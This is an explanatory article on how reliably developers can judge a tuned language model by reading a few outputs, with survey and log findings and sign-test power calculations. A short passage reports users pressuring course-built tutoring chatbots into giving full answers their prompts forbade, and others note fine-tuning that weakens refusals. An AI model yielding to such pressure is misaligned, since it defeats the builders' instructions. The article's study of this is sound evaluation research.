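# How reliable is it to judge a tuned AI model by reading a few outputs side by side?

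## What a side-by-side inspection is and what it is asked to decide

Side-by-side inspection is an informal way of checking whether a change to an AI language model has worked. A developer gives the old and new versions the same prompts, compares the outputs and forms an overall judgement, without a fixed number of outputs or a scoring rule. It is a common form of what practitioners call a "vibe check" or "vibe-testing", which is any informal judgement of a model from direct use. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) defines vibe-testing by the evaluator's freedom to adapt both the prompts and the criteria for judging the answers. A benchmark fixes both, since it is a standard set of test questions with a set scoring method. The freedom to adapt them lets a developer test the work that the product will do, but it also means that two careful people can inspect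 the same pair of models and reach opposite verdicts.

Tuning is any change meant to alter how a model behaves. The simplest kind is a new prompt, where the developer rewrites the standing instructions that the model receives before every user's message. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. The developer collects sample questions with the answers they want, and further training adjusts the weights until the model tends to produce similar answers. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, written for a service the company is now winding down, sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with fifty. Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged and alters activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes on the way to each word. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes one method, which takes the average difference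 between activations that go with a trait and activations that go with its opposite, scales it, and adds it at one layer while the model is answering. Any of these changes can have side effects. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), which examines prompting and steering together, treats the loss of general capability as a central concern.

### An example: the shorter support assistant

Suppose a developer runs a customer-support assistant for an online shop, and its answers are too long. The developer tunes it to answer more briefly without losing accuracy. They then read eight pairs of old and new answers, prefer the new one in six and the old one in two, and ship the new version. The whole process takes perhaps 15 minutes and involves at least five decisions.

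The developer first chooses eight prompts, about a late parcel, a refund, a forgotten password and so on, to represent the thousands of questions that customers send. This choice can greatly affect the result. Itzhak and colleagues had language models judge pairs of answers to coding problems from the point of view of a particular kind of user. For a beginner, one model's win rate against its rival was 3% on the original problems, 6% after a neutral rewording and 77% on versions rewritten to suit a beginner. The OpenAI guide advises developers to set some examples aside before training, so that they can test the model on questions it was not trained on. It also suggests that they "Run some prompts and see" how the new model performs, which is roughly what the developer does here.

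Each version then produces one answer per prompt. Using only one answer is also a choice, because either version would word its reply differently on another try and might sometimes get the refund period wrong.

Before reading the outputs, the developer has to decide what counts as better and whether to look at the labels. When Itzhak and colleagues asked 51 users which criteria they judged outputs by, 92% picked correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with their own workflow. These criteria can conflict, as when the shorter answer is clearer but leaves out the exception for sale items. Some people judge more systematically than others. *Results-Actionability Gap* (Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) describes interviews with nineteen practitioners, including the designer of a creative-writing assistant. She ran the same kind of prompt for many fictional characters, asked whether each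 reply would sound like a real person if spoken aloud, and entered a mark out of ten in a very large spreadsheet. The marks made her impressions easier to compare, but she still described the result as "based on vibes".

To base a decision on six preferences, the developer needs some idea of how many would be enough. Van der Maden and colleagues separate the construct (what one cares about, such as accuracy), the measurement (how one observes it) and the criterion (the level that counts as good). In the support example, the constructs are brevity and accuracy, and the measurement is one person's impression. There is no criterion, because the developer never said whether, for example, five out of eight would have been enough.

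Last, the developer stops after eight prompts, a number they did not choose in advance. If they would have tried a few more prompts at four against four but stop at six against two, the sample size depends on the result, which biases the count towards what they hoped to see.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A different draw early on can change the rest of the answer. Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, so in theory the same prompt always produces the same answer.

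Even at temperature zero, a model can give different answers to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that a large model given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature zero produced 80 distinct answers. All thousand were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight wrote "New York City". The cause was the varying load on the server. Computers round off when they add numbers, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of the total. A server handles requests in batches whose size depends on the load, and the batch size changes the order of the additions inside the model. Occasionally the difference is enough to swap the two most likely tokens.

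Random variation between runs matters less when a score averages over more questions. *Jais 3* (2026) reports running each model in an Arabic-centred family three times on every benchmark, changing only the random seed. Almost 90% of the scores moved by less than one point. The least stable benchmark had only 100 questions, and its standard deviation between runs was up to 4.2 points. Results from just eight questions would probably vary more.

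The model's own randomness is only half of the trouble, because the eight prompts are a draw as well. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses "prediction noise" for the variation between answers to one question and "data noise" for the variation that comes from having asked these questions and not others equally good. For a model's score $A$ on question $x$ with random seed $\epsilon$, the two add up:

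$$\operatorname{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_x\big[\operatorname{E}_\epsilon[A]\big]}_{\text{data noise}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big]}_{\text{prediction noise}}$$

Together they make up sampling noise. Wang illustrates data noise with two models that always give the same answer when a question is repeated. Model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right, and model B gets 52. Another hundred questions of the same sort would typically move either score by about five, so a lead of two is very little evidence that B is better.

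Averaging several answers to each prompt reduces prediction noise, but only new prompts reduce data noise. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) derives this for a test with eight responses to each of 200 prompts. Wang found, across a very large number of model pairs, that prediction noise is usually the larger of the two when both models answer the same questions. So the support developer would learn something by generating the answers again. Comparing two samples from the old version would be more informative, because any difference between them must be due to chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind.

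### Win rate, ground truth, blinding and power

The win rate is the share of paired comparisons, excluding ties, in which the judge prefers the tuned version. Six wins and two losses give a win rate of 75%. If the developer had called the two losses ties, the same six wins would have given 100%, so a win rate is hard to interpret without the number of pairs and ties.

A preference need not track correctness. Ground truth is an independent standard of what is correct, such as a verified answer key or a full set of program tests. For the support assistant it would be the shop's actual policies, and checking against them is a different activity from asking which reply reads better. (OpenAI's *Model optimization*, a companion guide, also applies the phrase to the human-written answers that developers train on, which are only as correct as the people who wrote them.)

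In a blinded comparison, the judge does not know which version wrote which output. This guards against confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, notice and weigh evidence in favour of what one already believes. Medical trials blind patients and staff for similar reasons, and *Blinding in Clinical Trials* warns that once knowledge of the treatment has biased the results, no analysis can reliably remove the bias. The support example is hard to blind because the new answers are shorter, so the developer will recognise them even with the labels hidden.

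Statistical power is the probability that a test of a given size detects a real difference of a given size. Suppose the developer ships the new version if it wins at least six of eight pairs, and it would win 60% of pairs in the long run. Under a binomial model, this rule has about a 32% chance of detecting the improvement. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a test will usually detect. If "usually" means four times in five, the new version would need a true win rate of about 80%. Two equally good versions can also produce six wins out of eight by luck, so that result is only weak evidence that the new version is better.

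### Three questions in one reading

"It works", says the developer, and the sentence runs together three claims that need different evidence.

A side-by-side inspection is used partly to decide whether the target behaviour changed. For brevity, a word count is enough, and if all eight new answers are a third of the old length, eight is probably plenty. Accuracy is harder to judge because errors may be rare and a confident wrong answer reads much like a right one.

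Another claim is that the model is now better overall. A win rate is evidence about this if the prompts resemble what customers ask and the developer's taste resembles theirs.

The remaining claim is that nothing else got worse. A regression is a behaviour that gets worse because of a change meant to improve something else, and a handful of ordinary prompts is unlikely to reveal one. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes a nearly identical case, in which a developer fine-tunes a customer-support model on ordinary dialogue and wonders whether it has become less likely to refuse harmful requests. Eight questions about parcels cannot show whether it has, because they contain nothing the model ought to refuse. To look for such shifts, Yoshida and colleagues gave 1,523 safety-related prompts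 to each of 213 fine-tuned models.

These questions can have different answers. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a small multilingual model to write one-sentence news summaries. The summaries shrank from 150 characters to about 70, and their overlap with reference summaries rose by 8.2 points, though part of that gain came from the one-sentence format. But the model's general task score fell, and a safety measure on Korean, scored by an automatic filter, worsened by 4.5 points. Someone reading a few old and new summaries would have seen the improvement but not the declines in general performance and safety.

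Brevity can make a model's answers less accurate. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models either neutral instructions or instructions to be concise, then asked questions that included some based on false or satirical stories. The instructions to be concise made 11 of the 17 models significantly less resistant to misinformation, by up to 20%. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that a short answer leaves little room to explain why a claim is false. A customer who asks how to use a 90-day guarantee that the shop does not offer needs that explanation.

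In April 2026, a real case like the support example happened at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to the company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, its engineers added an instruction to Claude Code, a programming assistant, limiting final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing found no regressions. After release, one evaluation in a broader set showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after shipping it. Anthropic had done far more than read eight pairs of outputs, and it had answered the question about length, but it missed a regression that its first set of tests did not cover.

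### Noise and bias

An inspection can go wrong because there are too few pairs, or because the reader makes errors that more pairs wouldn't fix. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein explain the difference with rifle targets in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from their 2021 book. Noise is random scatter in the shots. Bias is systematic deviation from the bull's-eye, even if the shots are tightly grouped. Someone looking at the back of the target, where the bull's-eye isn't visible, can still see the scatter but can't tell that a tight group is in the wrong place.

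The developer doesn't know the correct verdict, so repeating the inspection can reveal noise but not bias. Running the eight prompts again will show how much the outputs vary, and reading the same pairs again next week will show how much the reader's judgments vary. Kahneman and colleagues report that when software developers estimated the completion time of the same task on two separate days, their estimates differed by 71% on average. But a developer who overrates short answers will overrate them again next week, and the consistency will feel like confirmation. Finding that error requires an outside check, such as ground truth or a reader with different leanings.

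Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, put the same distinction into a formula. They studied language models that score other models' answers, so it carries over to human readers only by analogy, but the structure is general. With $n$ prompts, $m$ answers to each and $K$ judges drawn from a panel of $K_{\text{tot}}$, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{V_{\text{prompts}}}{n} + \frac{V_{\text{answers}}}{nm} + \frac{V_{\text{leftover}}}{nmK} + \frac{V_{\text{judges}}}{K}\left(1-\frac{K-1}{K_{\text{tot}}-1}\right)$$

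The terms represent, in order, differences between prompts, differences between answers to one prompt, leftover noise in the judging, and the judges' systematic leanings. Adding prompts shrinks every term except the last, which does not contain $n$ and shrinks only with more judges. In the support example, $n$ is eight and both $m$ and $K$ are one. Reading eight hundred pairs instead would not reduce the error from the developer's own leanings.

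When Zhu and colleagues had five models judge one another on 80 conversational questions, three different models came first, depending on the judge. A fourth, a small Qwen model, tied for first by its own scoring but came last by consensus. A bias shared by all five judges would not show up in the formula.

A bias distorts a side-by-side comparison only if it favours one version. A strict reader marks both versions down equally, so the difference between them stays the same. But a reader who prefers short answers, or who knows which version took a week to build, may favour one of them. The choice of prompts can also bias the result. If the developer picks only the kind of question that the tuning was meant to fix, using eighty prompts instead of eight will not correct the bias.

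Researchers can study noise with statistical theory and with reanalyses that cut large human comparisons down to a handful of pairs, and bias with experiments that hide the labels or swap the order of the answers. Case histories of tuned and released models are harder to classify, because when an impression from a few outputs proves wrong, it is often unclear whether the developer happened to see eight unrepresentative outputs or would have misjudged any number.

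## How often developers judge by reading a few outputs: surveys, interviews and usage logs

The support developer who shipped a new version after reading eight pairs is a made-up example. The exact number of real developers who work that way is unknown, because none of the studies cited here includes a count of the outputs that professional developers read before accepting a tuned model. Researchers have measured whether practitioners trust their own reading, whether people check outputs at all, and how many test conversations one group of builders held with their own chatbots. These results make it very likely that informal reading is common, but they are much weaker evidence of how few outputs people read or how often the reading settles the decision.

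### Four surveys with similar percentages

Four surveys have produced headline figures between 71% and 82%. *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* (Zhou, Daumé and colleagues, 2022) combines 18 interviews with a survey of 61 people who worked on natural language generation (NLG), or software that writes text. *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024) is based on interviews and a survey of Microsoft staff who were adding language models to the company's products. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) includes a survey of people who build AI agents, systems in which a model uses other software to carry out a task in several steps. Itzhak and colleagues recruited volunteers on social media for a survey about vibe-testing.

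| Survey | Who answered | What the percentage counts | Result | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, 2022 | NLG practitioners, mostly academic | Trust manual inspection over automated approaches | 71% | 61 in the survey |
| Nahar and colleagues, 2024 | Microsoft staff working with language models | Mentioned spending manual effort | 76.6% | At most 182 |
| Pan and colleagues, July to October 2025 | Builders of agents in production or pilot use | Use some form of human checking | 74% | 31 |
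| Itzhak and colleagues, April 2026 | Volunteers from X, Reddit and similar sites | Have ever vibe-tested a model | 82% | 51 |

These four findings don't confirm a single fact, because the respondents were answering different questions. Nobody asked them whether they decide by reading a few old and new outputs.

The 71% figure is best treated as historical, because Zhou and colleagues published their study in May 2022, about six months before ChatGPT appeared. The figure comes from a later summary by van der Maden and colleagues, who add that 77% of the respondents evaluated systems mainly to report results in academic papers, and that 54% believed in using as many metrics as possible. The preference for reading outputs therefore predates the current generation of models, and it existed among people who also published many automatic scores. A researcher who trusts inspection more than a score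 may still inspect hundreds of outputs, so the 71% doesn't show that respondents judged systems by reading only a few.

That summary also misstates the Microsoft figure. Van der Maden and colleagues write that teams spend 76.6% of their effort on manual testing, but in the original, 76.6% of survey respondents "mentioned spending manual effort". This is a share of people, so someone who spends one afternoon a month reading outputs counts as much towards it as someone who does nothing else. Nahar and colleagues do not print the exact question. They list the answer under a challenge they describe as manual testing being common but laborious and inefficient. One interviewee explained that the work is hard to automate because "it requires us to keep our brain on".

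The 76.6% figure also comes from a small sample at one company. Nahar and colleagues couldn't identify exactly who worked on language-model features, so they emailed 12,878 people who had contributed to code repositories containing language-model code. Only 332 responded (under 3%), and 182 of those went on to the part of the survey about language models. If all 182 answered the question, 76.6% is about 139 people.

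Many of those people also had other methods. About 51% of respondents had tried using a language model to judge outputs, and 37% had tried A/B testing changes such as a new prompt or model. (In an A/B test, developers give some users the old version and others the new one, then compare the results.) About 30% had automated evaluations that ran on a schedule. The share who spent manual effort and the share who had tried a model as a judge add up to 127%, so at least 27% had done both if the same people answered each question. The share who spent manual effort is therefore a poor estimate of how many relied on reading alone.

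The interviews come closer to describing judgment from a few outputs. One participant recalled that red teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system misbehave, "used to be very random", with staff giving the model a few prompts to see whether any set off an offensive reply. The participant said the process had since become more sophisticated. Another said that after a change of model or prompt "you have to go through everything again". A team that edits its prompt several times a week has an obvious reason to recheck only some outputs, though Nahar and colleagues do not report how much such teams reread.

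### Human checking without pairs

The survey of agent builders has the most precise wording. Pan and colleagues received 306 responses and kept the 86 that described systems in production or pilot use. Only 31 people answered the question about checking, because it was in an optional second part. Respondents selected "any/all" of the methods "currently integrated into your system" that gave them confidence in the quality of its outputs. The manual options were expert review, checking citations by hand, crowdsourced evaluation and red teaming. About 23 of the 31 chose at least one of these.

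In their abstract, Pan and colleagues say these systems depend "primarily" on human evaluation. The survey question doesn't support "primarily", because respondents could tick several methods and did not rank them. Just over half used model-based checks, and 39% combined those with human ones. The 31 respondents were not a random sample of agent builders, but even if they had been, the 95% confidence interval for the share using human evaluation would run from roughly 57% to 86%.

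A larger difficulty is that people often check an agent's outputs for reasons unrelated to comparing versions. In one of the 20 case studies that accompany the survey, an agent recommends how to deal with a fault in a computer system, and engineers carry out the recommendation if they agree with it. Each engineer judges one output in live use, without an older version to compare it with. In other cases, a model scores every response and passes the doubtful ones to an expert, along with a random sample of those it was confident about. The expert does read outputs, but as part of an ongoing inspection, and can end up reading many of them.

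In the case studies, 15 of the 20 teams (75%) had no benchmark set, not even one of their own. They relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring of the live system. Lacking a benchmark makes it possible to decide by impression, but it doesn't show that a team did so. An A/B test can involve thousands of users without any developer reading a pair of outputs, and the five teams with benchmarks may well have glanced at a few outputs before running them. One team does seem close to the support developer, since it used no automated methods and adjusted its agent by hand for each client in response to feedback.

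Pan and colleagues found that 14 of the 20 teams used off-the-shelf models without changing the weights. Among 53 survey respondents, 34% wrote their prompts entirely by hand, 45% wrote them by hand with help from a language model, and 9% used software that optimises prompts automatically. For most of these teams, tuning means rewriting instructions by hand. The new output appears within seconds or minutes, and reading it is the easiest test available. Most teams very likely do read it, and some probably do no further testing.

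### Volunteers for a survey about vibe-testing

Itzhak and colleagues asked the most direct question of the four: "Have you ever vibe-tested an AI model?" Of 51 respondents, 42 said yes, seven were not sure and two said no. The survey counted any informal evaluation through direct use, whether conscious or unconscious. That definition includes almost anyone who has tried a new chatbot and formed an opinion of it. Someone who had done this only once, years ago, could also answer yes.

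When respondents chose from a list of things they typically do, 73.5% picked trying tasks from their own work. Comparing outputs from different models was the second most common method, at 65.3%. Only 38.8% said they rerun the same prompt to see whether the answer is stable. About half improvise their prompts each time, and 10% have a consistent set. Someone who improvises and doesn't save the prompts can't test the next version on the same ones, so any comparison with the old version relies partly on memory.

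These respondents were mostly users comparing rival products. A developer who compares a model with its tuned version may be looking at smaller differences, and has usually put work into one of the two. The survey shows that side-by-side comparison is a familiar habit among technical people, but it doesn't measure how often they use it to approve their own changes.

The respondents were also self-selected. Itzhak and colleagues posted the invitation on social media, offered no payment, and put the title "Vibe-Testing AI Systems" at the top of the form, so people who vibe-test had more reason to fill it in. If only 40% of technical users vibe-test, but they are six times as likely to respond as those who don't, the survey would find 80%, very near the actual result. Nobody knows the real ratio, and six may be too high, but a larger sample recruited in the same way would not remove the problem.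 The response rate at Microsoft was low, so a similar bias could have affected those results, since people who find evaluation burdensome may be more willing to answer questions about it.

Alongside the survey, Itzhak and colleagues collected 40 public reports in which people compared models: 20 YouTube videos, ten Reddit threads and ten blog posts or news articles. The collection can't show how common the practice is, because the researchers included only reports that described a concrete test and gave a subjective judgement, left out those that discussed only benchmark scores, and chose the final 40 for variety. The titles give some idea of the range in scale, from a video on "10 Real Use Cases" to one about using a model for a week. According to a footnote, the researchers themselves picked the two language models that helped them analyse the reports "via 'vibe-testing'".

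### What practitioners say they do, and why

Interviews reach fewer people than surveys but can establish why developers read outputs. Van der Maden and colleagues held their 19 interviews, each 45 to 60 minutes long, between February and May 2025. They found participants through professional networks, social media and industry conferences. Most participants built products on other companies' models, and a few had experimented with fine-tuning small ones. Twelve of the 19 described vibe checks. The interviews were open-ended, so the other seven may also do them but not have mentioned it.

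Participants valued these checks but had trouble describing them. One called them "irreplaceable", and another said that the most important evaluation was the individual designer's vibing. Only three could explain at all clearly what they did. This makes the practice hard to measure by questionnaire, because a person who can't say what a vibe check consists of is unlikely to remember how many outputs it involved.

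For some participants, the quick look was only a first stage. A data scientist who worked on tools for law enforcement would try some prompts by hand to explore a model and decide what to look for. He then generated many more responses, with different models, prompts and settings, and put them in a spreadsheet for users to rate, which gave him a larger comparison for choosing between versions. Across the whole group, 17 participants collected feedback from users, 15 consulted experts in the subject and 13 used automated tests.

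Other teams never reached a second stage. A software engineer who had looked for a sound method said that his team "ended up with just some sort of vibe, feeling". Another participant reported that some teams launch without evaluating at all. Van der Maden and colleagues do not count how many of the 12 decided a release by vibe check.

They do offer an argument about why the practice persists. Zhou and colleagues had described practitioners as being in an in-between phase, waiting for better metrics, and Nahar and colleagues had treated manual testing as a burden. Van der Maden and colleagues think that reading outputs and interpreting them may be a necessary adaptation to language models, which researchers should support and not try to replace. They give four reasons:

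- A general-purpose model is not built for any one product, so a good score on a general benchmark is no guarantee that it will work in that product.
- Outputs vary from run to run, and users can reasonably disagree about which answer is right, so there is often no ground truth to score against.
- Familiar metrics produce numbers that don't indicate what to change. One participant's team measured groundedness, meaning whether an answer is supported by the customer's documents, and nobody could tell her what they would do if the score came out at 0.5.
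- New evaluation frameworks take time to learn, and busy teams often judge that they aren't worth it.

This is a good case for having somebody read the outputs, but a much weaker case for reading only a few. A person who reads a bad answer can often see that it is rude, evasive or about the wrong product, which a score of 0.5 doesn't show. The second reason even supports reading more of them. One participant spoke of outputs that worked "two times in five". A developer who tries such a system once has a 40% chance of seeing it succeed, and would need a fair number of attempts to tell it apart from one that works three times in five.

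The interviews also suggest that developers' impressions can differ from those of their users. One team gave its chatbot to a range of users, and a young Black woman told them it seemed patronising, though it had not seemed so to the team. Another participant described tests in which a system did something only roughly related to what the user had asked. The technical staff considered it a bug, but the user was delighted and said it had done just what they wanted. The developers would not have learned of either reaction by reading more outputs themselves.

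Three studies across four years found this habit, but that doesn't show it is necessary. People would also keep doing it if it were just easier, quicker and more enjoyable than building a test set. Interviews can't show which explanation is right, because they record what participants say they do and don't check whether their verdicts were correct. Van der Maden and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on self-report, and that calling the difficulties fundamental partly reflects their own outlook as researchers in human-computer interaction. They defend the practice more strongly than the other researchers cited here, but they still advise making the checks more systematic.

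### What builders did when a platform kept the logs

Usage logs avoid the problems of memory and self-description. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, studied 87 university educators who built chatbots as an assignment for an online course on AI. Each educator wrote a prompt on Playlab, a platform that stored every conversation anyone had with the resulting chatbots. The educators built 214 chatbots between February 2025 and July 2026. The logs contain 1,740 conversations, and in 713 of them, builders were testing their own chatbots.

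The median educator held three test conversations. The middle half held between two and eight, and one person held 99. The five most active educators did half of all the testing, so an average would overstate how much the others tested. For 61% of the chatbots they tested, educators did all the testing within one day and before release.

Xiao and colleagues had a language model sort the chatbots into four groups by how their builders had tested them, and checked a sample of its decisions by hand. The builders had all just completed lessons on how to evaluate AI outputs. They repeatedly tested and refined 14% of the chatbots. They ran a small number of purposeful tests on another 29%, such as playing a student and asking for the first day of class. They explored 39% casually, with messages such as "teach me something" or "now what?", and did no real testing on the remaining 19%.

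Three conversations is the closest figure in this literature to a count of what people look at before they accept a prompt, but it does not count side-by-side comparisons. A conversation may contain several outputs. Playlab also keeps no accessible history of prompt edits, so the logs do not show whether a builder compared answers from before and after a change.

Real users held 902 conversations with 36 of the chatbots, and about 75% of the replies were consistent with the chatbot's instructions. Xiao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.05 between the amount of testing and the rate of failure, which is practically zero. Testing may still have a modest benefit, because with only 36 chatbots the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to nearly +0.4. A benefit could also be hard to see because builders have more reason to keep testing a chatbot that keeps failing, so the most heavily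 tested chatbots may have been the most troublesome to begin with.

It is more informative to compare what builders tried with what users later did. Xiao and colleagues listed the kinds of routine use that each released chatbot received, and found that its builder had already tried 91% of them. This is impressive for an informal procedure that often consisted of a handful of conversations, and it reflects the fact that the builders were teachers, who know what students ask.

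Builders did much worse on adversarial use, in which people try to get a chatbot to do something it shouldn't, such as write their essay for them. Users did this with 14 of the chatbots, in 23 combinations of chatbot and type of attempt. Builders had tried six of the 23 beforehand, or 26%. With numbers this small, two or three more attempts by builders would have moved the percentage noticeably, but they wouldn't explain the gap between 26% and 91%.

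Chatbots commonly failed by giving the full answer to a problem they were supposed to help the student solve. This made up 38% of the failures in users' conversations and 4% of those in builders' conversations. In 92% of the cases with users, the builders had anticipated the risk and written in the chatbot's prompt that it should not give direct answers. But users tried to extract answers from eight of the chatbots, and the builders had tested for that on only two of them. Holding ten friendly conversations instead of three would not have exposed the weakness.

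*Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), a laboratory study by Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, had already found a similar tendency among people without AI expertise who were designing prompts. According to Xiao and colleagues' summary, participants judged a prompt from a single trial and generalised too far from one success. They also relied on their experience of giving instructions to people, which is a poor guide because a person who follows an instruction once will probably follow it again, whereas a model may ignore it on the next run.

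Neither group were professional developers, who might test more because they know that outputs vary and have more at stake. Anthropic's weeks of internal testing on Claude Code, for example, covered far more than three conversations. But professionals may also change prompts much more often than a teacher on a course does, and spend less time on each change. The available studies can't show which effect is larger. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a platform could store each version of a prompt with the responses it produced. If a tool for professional developers did this and also recorded which responses the developer opened before keeping or undoing a change, researchers could count the outputs directly.

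## How many pairs a conclusion needs: the statistics

The number of pairs a developer needs to read before keeping a change depends mainly on the size of the difference. Eight is plenty for some differences, so if a developer had read eight, a critic would still have to show that this was too few. The arithmetic for this is old, and most of it starts from coin flips.

### Six wins out of eight

Suppose the old and new support assistants are equally good, so that the developer's preference in each pair is as random as a coin flip. Eight flips can fall in 256 equally likely ways. Of these, 28 have exactly six heads, eight have seven and one has eight, so a version that is no better will win at least six pairs about 14% of the time. Six wins for the old version would have been just as striking, so the usual calculation counts both directions:

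$$p = 2\times\frac{28+8+1}{256}\approx 0.29$$

This is the sign test, so named because it uses only the sign of each difference (which version won) and ignores the margin. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this lopsided if the versions are equal. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. With eight pairs, one version must win all eight to reach significance, because seven to one gives a p of 0.07. With five pairs, no result is significant, since even five to zero gives 0.06.

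A high p-value doesn't show that the versions are equal. Six wins out of eight are consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 35% to 97% (the exact 95% confidence interval), so the new version might lose nearly two pairs in three or win almost every time.

A developer who only wants to pick the version more likely to be better can reasonably do without statistical significance when testing a prompt edit that takes a minute to undo. If every win rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely beforehand, six wins out of eight give a 91% probability that the new version is better. That assumption is generous, because most edits to a working prompt change little. If the true win rate could only be 55% or 45%, each equally likely beforehand, the same result gives a probability of 69%.

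Shorter readings go wrong more often. A tuned version with a true win rate of 40% is worse than the one it would replace, yet its chance of winning at least three pairs out of five is

$$10(0.4)^3(0.6)^2+5(0.4)^4(0.6)+(0.4)^5\approx 0.32$$

Anyone who ships whatever wins a best of five will therefore ship this version about one time in three.

### Why a dozen pairs can be enough

Write the true win rate as $0.5+\Delta$. In a sample of $n$ pairs, the observed win rate typically strays from the true one by about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, so $n$ has to be large enough to make that error small beside $\Delta$. A standard formula appears, with an allowance for ties, in Zhang and Fan (2026), in *The Resolution Blind Spot*. Without the allowance it is

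$$n\approx\frac{\left(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta}\sqrt{1-4\Delta^2}\right)^2}{4\Delta^2}$$

Here $z_{\alpha/2}=1.96$ holds false alarms to 5%, counting both directions, and $z_{\beta}=0.84$ sets the power at 80%.

| True win rate | Pairs needed, ties excluded | Wins needed for p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 420 |
| 60% | 194 | 112 |
| 70% | 47 | 31 |
| 80% | 20 | 15 |
| 90% | 12 (exact test) | 10 |

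The formula is an approximation. Exact calculations by Zhang and Fan raise the first two entries slightly, to 786 and 199. For a 90% win rate, the formula gives ten pairs, which is too few, so the table uses the exact test for that entry.

Because the formula divides by $\Delta$ squared, halving the advantage roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed. Large effects therefore need few pairs. A version with a true win rate of 90% wins at least ten pairs out of 12 about 89% of the time, while an equally good version does so about 2% of the time. If a new prompt is supposed to stop the assistant from replying in the wrong language, or to cut every answer to a third of its length, a dozen pairs are enough to tell whether it did.

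Improvements are harder to detect once the obvious faults are gone and each further edit helps a little. A comparison on twenty test cases, a number some guides suggest starting with, would detect a true win rate of 60% only 13% of the time.

All these figures assume that the reader always recognises the better answer. If the reader picks the wrong one in 10% of pairs, at random, a true win rate of 60% shows up as 58%, and the exact requirement rises from 199 pairs to 312.

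### Ties, and pairs that resemble each other

The sign test drops ties, so they take time to read without adding to the count. If a fifth of the pairs are ties, getting 786 decisive pairs takes 983 prompts. Zhang and Fan also discard any pair on which their judge, a language model, changes its verdict when the two answers swap places. The judge did this on about 12% of pairs when the versions differed clearly and on as many as 21.5% when they were close, so comparisons between close versions, which need the most pairs, also lose the largest share of them.

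A win rate that leaves out ties can also make an improvement look bigger than it is. In *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM*, Keegan Wang (2026) describes a scheduling agent for home-care agencies, which decides whether to offer a given shift to a given caregiver. Wang fine-tuned a small model to replace the large one and compared their decisions on 880 cases. They differed on 77. In a blinded comparison, a professional scheduler preferred the small model's decision on 48 of these and the large model's on 29, a win rate of 62% (sign test, p = 0.040). But the models agreed on the other 803 cases, so the net gain was 19 decisions in 880, or about two percentage points.

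A tied total can also mislead. Zhang and Fan studied a project that fine-tuned a small model to teach computer science in Chinese. On 144 prompts, the judge preferred a redesigned version and the deployed version in 61 pairs each, and the engineer discarded the redesign. With 122 decisive pairs, the test had only about a 16% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%, so the result was poor evidence that the redesign had failed. On 1,359 multiple-choice questions with an answer key, the discarded version scored 2.87 points higher than the deployed one (p = 0.008). Zhang and Fan blame the shortage of pairs, but their account is only partly convincing. The judge compared written explanations, while the multiple-choice questions tested knowledge, so the judge might still have split evenly with thousands more pairs.

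The table also assumes that each pair brings independent information. Eight questions about late parcels do not, since a version that handles one of them well will probably handle the rest well. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If prompts come in groups of $m$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a group, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

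$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how sharing templates affects the variation in scores on school mathematics problems. The standard deviation of a model's score from one draw to another was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The within-template correlation was about 0.74, so by the formula the 100 problems from ten templates gave about as much information as 13 independent ones. Programming tasks from the same code repository were much less correlated, typically under 0.04. A developer can't know in advance how correlated customer questions will be, but spreading eight prompts over eight topics takes no extra work.

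### Error bars on a handful of outputs

Many evaluation reports calculate a 95% interval as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For six wins out of eight, this gives a win rate between 45% and 105%. For eight out of eight, it gives 100% with no uncertainty, although the exact 95% interval goes down to 63%.

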